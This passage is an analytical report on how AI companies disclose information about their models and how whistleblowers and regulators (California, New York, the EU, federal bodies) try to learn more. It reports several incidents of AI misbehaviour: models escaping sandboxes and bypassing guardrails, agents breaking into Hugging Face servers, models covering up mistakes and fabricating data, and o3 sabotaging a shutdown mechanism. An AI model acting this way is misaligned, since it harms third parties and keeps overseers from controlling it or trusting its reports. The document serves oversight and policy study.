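# AI company self-disclosure and whistleblowing: what oversight can and cannot learn from each

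## What do AI companies disclose, and what is whistleblowing?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and supply most of what outsiders know about them. *Self-disclosure* is information that a company selects, writes and releases about its own AI systems and practices, whether by choice or because a law requires it. People who work at these companies can also reveal inside information, and some of them are whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, concluded that developers deliberately disclose most of what anyone learns about their practices, and that employees or others disclose such information only "under exceptional circumstances".

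In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on Anthropic using both a public system card and unnamed sources. A *system card*, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, which the developer usually publishes at release. The card for Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5.5, showed that the model had tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run it, in 1.5% of runs of one test. The unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or done other things that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

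The two facts are compatible. Anthropic had built the 1.5% test out of tasks that the model could not solve without escaping, so the figure does not predict behaviour in ordinary use. According to Mills's sources, the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and at that volume even rare misbehaviour produces many incidents. Some of the incidents came from exercises in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused harm. Still, the card gives readers only the rate in one experiment, while people inside the company know how many runs there were in all, what happened in the others, and which episodes are still being investigated.

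### The channels of self-disclosure

Most self-disclosure by AI companies takes one of five forms. The company writes all five, so they differ mainly in what they cover, who sees the draft and who reads the final version.

| Channel | What it contains | Who checks it before release | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, risk judgements and safeguards for a model | Company staff; outside evaluators contribute some tests | Researchers, journalists, business customers, governments |
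| Frontier safety framework | The dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and what it will do when a model reaches them | The company, which can also amend it | Regulators, researchers, the company's own staff |
| Risk report | An argument about how much danger the company's models pose | The company, under review rules in its own framework | Specialists, governments |
| Incident report | What a system did, and what the company did about it | The company; now and then an investigator it invites | Those affected, authorities, the press |
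| Testimony to a legislature | A prepared statement, then answers to questions | Executives and lawyers; legislators can probe it only at the hearing | Legislators, the press |

Goldman (2025) reports in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that the system card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages, and quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who describes the audience for such documents as people like him, "a minority in the world", who try to keep track of where the technology is going. System cards can contain bad news. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that when it tested the model as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company had evaluated. OpenAI reported in the card for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that the model's "monitorability", roughly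 how well an overseer can follow what it is doing, was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

External checks on a system card are partial. An *external evaluator* is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or examines its practices, with access granted by the company or required by law. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names one, the nonprofit METR, and reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own judgement on automated AI research. To judge that statement, a reader would want to know how long and how deep METR's access was, whether the company paid METR, and what METR was free to publish. Bommasani and colleagues ask for clarity on all of these. A card can also change after publication. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic posted a list of changes, which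 included figures it had labelled with the wrong model's name.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company tested Mythos 5.1, judged "with some uncertainty" that it had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2, and based the safeguards for the public version on that judgment.

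The company sets the risk threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model crosses it. It can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from giving threat actors significant help to substituting for scarce expertise. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy itself but a clarification in the system card. Thezvi read it as a weakening, which seems right whatever the reasons for the change, because the new threshold is strictly harder for a model to meet.

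A risk report covers more than one model. Most of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the intentions of the people who build or use them. The report makes eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also has notes on unreleased models and on the rules for redaction. Anthropic's system cards rely on this report. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to the August report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

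Those incidents belong to the newest channel. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 that it would investigate and report misalignment, and described six instances in which models had, without permission, covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet. Whoever designs an incident-reporting system must decide which events count, what reports must include, who must report and who receives the reports. In American aviation, NASA, a public agency, collects confidential safety reports for the regulator. A company that reports on its own initiative decides all four points itself. OpenAI did bring in outsiders for its most serious case. After its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, METR investigated and published its own report.

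Testimony differs from other disclosures because the company doesn't choose the subject, and because a knowingly false answer to a congressional committee can be a crime. But legislators can only ask about things they already have some idea of, and a company may decline to answer outside a formal hearing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, accuses OpenAI of "refusing to tell" members of Congress who had asked about further incidents.

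### Measurements, promises and accounts of conduct

All of these documents mix a company's measurements, its promises, and its own account of what it has done. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. In the same list, OpenAI said it had added monitoring for misalignment wherever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools, and that this matched its internal set-up. In October, it made a promise in a statement that appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, saying it was "committed to embedding external assessors".

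Measurements are the easiest disclosures for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a published test or invent a new one. In May 2025, for example, the firm Palisade Research reported that in its own tests OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. However, companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of safety research.

A larger obstacle is that much of what the companies measure is not the released model. Nobody outside OpenAI has those 54,000 internal tasks. Anthropic ran its tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, and for one of them, on covert influence campaigns, it used a variant with reduced safety training. An outsider who tried the same prompts on the public product would be measuring something else. And some measurements concern the company as a whole. Anthropic wrote in the Opus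 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work, a claim that no amount of prompting can confirm or refute. METR, which did have access, later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, who argued that Anthropic could not then be confident that its November model was below the threshold. (The estimate was for a different internal model, though one of similar capability, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

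An outsider cannot test a promise on the day a company makes it, but can later check whether a promised public act took place, such as whether assessors arrived or a system card came out on time. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman could report both without inside help. Conditional promises are much harder to check. In November 2026 Anthropic told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The word "may" leaves the company free to do neither, and an outsider checking whether it kept to this statement would need to know what it had seen in its own tests and whether anyone there thought it was time to slow down or hold back.

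Checking a company's account of its own conduct mostly requires access to the company. Safeguards on public models are an exception, because a user can, for example, ask a forbidden question about pathogens and see whether the system blocks it. But outsiders can't tell from the product whether staff read the alerts from an internal monitor, or how a release decision was actually made. Anthropic described its release decision process in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and readers have to trust that description or find someone who was there. The same is true of nearly every statement about a model in *internal deployment*, which means use inside the company that built it, before or without public release, because outsiders have no model to test.

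### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

A *whistleblower* is a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, such as a board committee, a regulator or a member of a legislature. A *protected disclosure* is a report that meets legal tests for its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief, so the law protects the reporter from retaliation (dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm imposed because of the report). These tests vary from place to place, and much whistleblowing does not meet them. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This may be dangerous without being illegal, and many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct.

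Journalists use the word more loosely, and four other things often go by the same name.

A *leak* is an unauthorised release of inside information, usually to a journalist and usually without the source's name. For her November report, Mills had more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believed that the newest unreleased models could be safely released. The public can learn a lot from a leak, but a journalist cannot order a company to do anything, and readers cannot question a source they cannot identify. Both companies replied to the report on the record. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

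A researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned that AI could "kill us all" by 2030, and *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) called the researcher a whistleblower in its headline. The warning as quoted there is a forecast about the technology, which someone outside the company could also make. It would be whistleblowing if it included facts about what the company had done or knew, and went to someone who could act on them.

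In an open letter, people publicly argue for a change under their own names. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covers a well-known example from June 2024, in which current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warned about the dangers of advanced AI and argued for a right to speak about them. That letter carried weight because of its signatories' jobs, but people outside a company can also write one. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed. It was published the day before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026.

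Authorised contact with an external evaluator is the least dramatic of the four, since the employee passes on inside information at the employer's request. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he was the company's main technical point of contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Real cases often fall between these categories, and Korbak's is one. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". The three then addressed a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, as a whistleblower might, but they also published it as an open letter. OpenAI says an investigation found they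 had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). On OpenAI's account the case is closer to a leak, while on Korbak's he was doing authorised work. Which category fits depends on what he told METR and what his instructions allowed, and OpenAI did not address either in its public statement.

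## Why do governments depend on what the companies tell them?

The instructions Korbak worked under are presumably in OpenAI's files, along with most of what a government might want to know about the company's models. The servers that a developer owns or rents hold its model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), the records of the training run, the test results and the logs of what the model did when staff used it. An official who wants any of these has to get them from the company.

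Once an AI product is on the market, governments can learn about it from sources other than the company. Users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model deployed only inside the company produces none of these signals, although it may be riskier than the public version. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside information with nuclear power, where the regulator's inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

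A government could in principle do without the companies by training a comparable model and studying that, but the American body that tests AI models has far too little money to do so. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that federal rules should cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which is 100 times the centre's budget, or earn more than $500 million a year from AI.

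The centre can still write tests with partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, which then put them to about 30 models. Questions like these work on any model that the tester can reach, but they can't show what an unreleased model does when it has free access to a company's own code.

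The centre needs developers' consent to access unreleased models. Leading companies agreed under the Biden administration to share details of their models, and the Trump administration at first kept that approach. The UK's AI Security Institute has substantially more money, but it also tests by agreement because no British statute requires developers to hand over their models. These agreements can let government researchers examine a model closely before release, but a company can legally refuse, allow less time for testing, or provide an earlier version of the model.

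The researchers' findings may also not reach others. Head Topics reports that CAISSI stopped publishing its regular safety assessments in August 2026. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and former officials say staff have had to report informally to a White House office.

### The circular problem

Regulators normally first establish that a law applies to an activity, then demand information about it, judge whether the company has complied, and enforce the law. Kwon and Casper argue that for internal AI systems this process fails at the first step. Whether a law applies can depend on how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do and what staff use it for. The company has those facts, and the regulator may have no power to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

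The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, is the clearest example of a law that would rely on companies to reveal that it covers them. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training, which several laws use to decide who is covered) and uses it for its own AI research without selling access to it. The company would probably have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that has not complied. It defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to this model. The company could ignore the law for years, and the department would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

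California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does better because it applies as soon as a developer has begun training at that scale and explicitly mentions internal use. But the state keeps no register of developers. The company must also review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", which the statute does not define. Researchers might first try the model on a few experiments, then two teams might come to rely on it, and half a year later it might run most of the company's overnight jobs. Lawyers could argue that the review was due on almost any date in those six months.

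New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a register of large developers. A large developer must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. New York will then know which companies to ask for information, but not which systems they run internally or how capable those systems are.

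European law covers internal use indirectly. The EU AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and a recital treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in serious internal use, but nobody has tested that reading, and it concerns use inside the EU, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco may well fall outside it. They also expect that for internal systems the Commission would mostly see a high-level description of the company's processes, because the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market. That is hard to reconcile with the recital, which shows how unsettled the law is on this point.

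Governments' dependence on companies grows after a system is first assessed. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, through further training, new tools and new workflows. By March it may be far more capable. Each daily change looks small, and under SB 53, RAISE and the EU's code of practice, the company largely judges whether a change is big enough to need a new report.

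This circularity matters most for a developer that nobody suspects of having a powerful model. No regulator doubts that the law covers OpenAI or Anthropic, so regulators only need to learn which internal systems those companies have this month and what those systems have done. Officials can write to a well-known company at any time, but a useful letter has to name a specific system or event.

### What the laws make companies hand over

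| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU: AI Act with its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework; a report with each new model released | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Summary of training content; summaries of the safety documents where needed |
| Sent to the authority | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Much the same, plus registration | Safety framework; a detailed report on each high-risk model placed on the market |
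| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| May the authority verify? | It receives reports; the law sets up no independent check | It receives reports; the law sets up no independent check | Yes, by demanding documents and evaluating models itself |

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, set out the Californian duties. The full set applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish a frontier safety framework and then keep to it, on pain of a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Before SB 53 a company could abandon its own framework without legal consequence,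 so this was a real change. (The same law protects some whistleblowers.)

The reports on internal use give less detail. Companies send them confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the statute requires "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk, not the test data or the raw incident logs. A company may also replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. An official reading a summary therefore has the company's description of its own assessment, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in the statute that would let the office check that description against the system.

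Incident reports should be more revealing, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a death or injury that follows a model escaping control or someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights. It also covers a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke deception. An AI system can break into another company's servers without meeting any of these conditions. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake.

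OpenAI has since asked California to expand SB 53, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. On 18 November 2026, California published its own recommendations for new legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

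New York's law closely follows California's. Its shorter deadline of 72 hours means the state learns of an incident sooner, but it doesn't help the state judge whether the company's report is complete.

The EU's rules start at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, and most large developers meet them by signing a code of practice. Meta has declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance another way. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The breach category matters most here because companies must report a serious breach even if there are no casualties. After the initial report, the company sends progress reports at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days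 of the resolution. Under the code, the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, receives the framework and the model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets summaries, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive material.

The Commission can also seek information beyond what companies report. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps it can take. Under Article 91, it can require documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and it can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Fines for inadequate safeguards run up to €15 million or 3%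 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

### What happens when officials ask

Within a month, the Commission had used its power to demand information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, more than 30 letters about transparency and copyright went to developers that had not published summaries of their training data. News reports, which are less detailed, often describe these letters as being about safety. A separate set of requests dealt with security,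 outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not say who received this second set, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October and that a request implies no finding of a breach. Public accounts up to early December describe questions and answers, but no evaluation, fine or recall. The EU has the strongest legal means of checking what a company tells it, but it is too early to say whether it will use more than the mildest of them.

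American states have tried another way around the circular problem. A state attorney general can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry without first showing that an AI law covers a particular model. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used this kind of power to order OpenAI to produce records on what the subpoena calls the "July 2026 Intrusion". The subpoena's definition of that term begins with the events described in OpenAI's own blog post about Hugging Face, because Alabama had to describe what it was requesting and the public description available to it was OpenAI's.

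California went further but, by its own account, got little. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI responded with a little already public material, some "self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about them. The state is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, and no court has yet tested its claims (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

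OpenAI disputes that it hides information. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He pointed to the technical report and the independent report it had published, and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can publish a lot about one well-known incident and still hand over little about the other 79. If the complaint is right about the subpoena, OpenAI answered even a legal order mainly with material it had already chosen to release, and the state must now go through a court to get more.

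### The federal position

Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to report on their frontier models, and the existing arrangements are voluntary. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the arrangements, which include a classified process for measuring what the models can do. Because the review is tied to release, it does not cover models that a company keeps to itself.

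Later that month, the administration showed that it could block a product within days despite having very little information of its own. Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. The administration then imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off public access worldwide because it could not screen out foreign users in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then the White House had also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

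The terms of the voluntary review are hard to find out. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In October three federal bodies, including CAISSI, issued guidance on incidents in which AI agents break the limits set for them. They asked developers to share details of such incidents, and of near-misses, with CAISSI and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance fits the events of summer 2026 much better than California's definition does, but no developer has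 to follow it.

Several bills would impose legal duties on AI developers, and all of them raise the question of preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws on the same subject. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report critical incidents to federal regulators. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, which would suspend the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

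In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to congressional offices. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess each company periodically. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the central duties in SB 53 and RAISE.

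Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that the draft would nullify most of the states' flagship AI laws while making it very hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous model. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces comments by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, chiefly because regulators could write far fewer rules of their own and would have less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He thought the draft was better than FRONTIER on auditors' access to information.

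Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that appears at length in thezvi's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the company had always wanted Congress to override state AI safety law only in return for "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be narrow. He thought common federal rules made sense for public disclosure of tests and for incident reports, while states would keep their laws on whistleblowers and liability. He promised to revise the draft so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down, but he did not offer to return the disclosure duties to the states.

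Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* presents the company's draft as contradicting its June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Strictly, the two are consistent, because the June statement applies only if there is no strong federal law, and the dispute is over whether this draft would be one. On information alone, Anthropic has a fair case, because its draft provides for regular outside evaluation and neither SB 53 nor RAISE does. But the reports would go only to the Commerce Department, whose testing centre has a small budget and no permanent head, and has generally not published since August. If the department did nothing with the reports, states could not demand their own.

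The November elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, have probably ended the chances of broad preemption of state laws for now. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Companies do that work in-house, often with models that nobody outside the company can use, so the new duties would cover the work that federal officials now know least about.

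## How much do the companies publish, and what do they leave out?

AI companies decide what the public can read about their models, apart from the few documents that laws now require. Two projects track how much they publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) counted what 13 companies had disclosed. A panel of experts graded the safety practices of nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

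### How the transparency index works

A foundation model is a large AI model with many uses, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Wan and colleagues, most of them at American universities, asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company had disclosed about its flagship model. They call these questions indicators. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern what happens after release. A company earns the point for risk evaluation, for example, only if it tested the model for risks before release and published the results at release.

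In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write reports on themselves. Seven agreed (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer), half as many as the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team used public material to write reports on six companies that it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

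Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to contest them or disclose more. On average, companies clarified or changed about 19 answers, which raised their scores by almost 10 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the team wrote, partly because companies could include facts they had never published.

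The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The best-known developers landed in between, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. (Elsewhere the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but those figures don't fit its own average.)

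Wan and colleagues infer from the wide spread in scores that disclosure is mostly a choice, since nothing stopped IBM from answering almost everything. But IBM may have less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, a hundredth of the yearly research spending at which Anthropic's proposed federal rules would start to apply. IBM's score is therefore good evidence that a company can answer these questions, but weaker evidence that a frontier developer could answer them while giving up as little.

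### The thinnest subjects

Companies disclosed least about their training data. The average company earned 15% of the points on the size and make-up of the data and on whether outsiders could obtain or reproduce it, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. The averages were 25% for how much customers use the models and for what, 26% for computing power, and 29% for the models' wider impact. Ten companies gave no key information on the environmental impact of building their models.

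Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run took. Outsiders need that figure to judge whether the California, New York or EU rules apply to a given model, and they usually have to rely on estimates.

The companies also disclosed little about risk, scoring 32%. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results on time. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. If the questions were in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, so a company can report its results accurately and still give a false impression of its model.

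The overall score is a poor guide to what companies disclose about danger, because every indicator counts the same. A company gains as much from disclosing its water use as from publishing a risk evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points on computing power or the properties of their data, yet each earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% on the safeguards built into the model, much more than Google or Meta. The index covers released flagship models, so it has no indicator for what a model does when its developer uses it internally.

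Companies leave out some information because they do not have it. IBM and Writer told the team that they lacked data from their business customers on how much those customers used their models. The Future of Life Institute gives a graver example from the American military campaign against Iran. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

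### Did transparency really fall?

The index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Much of the fall comes from changes in which companies the team scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged less than 22. The paper gives enough figures to compare eight companies across 2024 and 2025, and their average fell from about 53 to 47, a third of the overall drop.

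That modest fall combines large gains and large losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all lost points, and their average fell from about 50 to 35. So the headline is roughly right about the size of the drop for the companies that matter most to AI safety.

It is harder to say whether their disclosure fell by as much, because the team also rewrote the indicators. Of the 100, nine stayed the same, 36 were altered and 55 were new. Many became stricter. Before 2025, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. A few became easier to meet. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, and it can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information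 and saying who has it.

The way the team gathered information changed too. All nine companies scored in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, and some of that is probably due to the missing report. (Mistral had also moved from a flagship whose weights anyone could download to one it kept closed.)

The best evidence of a real decline is that a few companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still gave the type of chips it used, but replaced the number of chips with the total hours of use. These cases make it likely that the large developers became less open, but they are too few to show by how much.

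The team published these results in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described them as the latest in October 2026. The scores therefore predate the Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules. Wan and colleagues expected future scores to rise because the EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026 the Commission sent letters about missing summaries, which suggests that many developers were slow to comply.

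### A panel's grades

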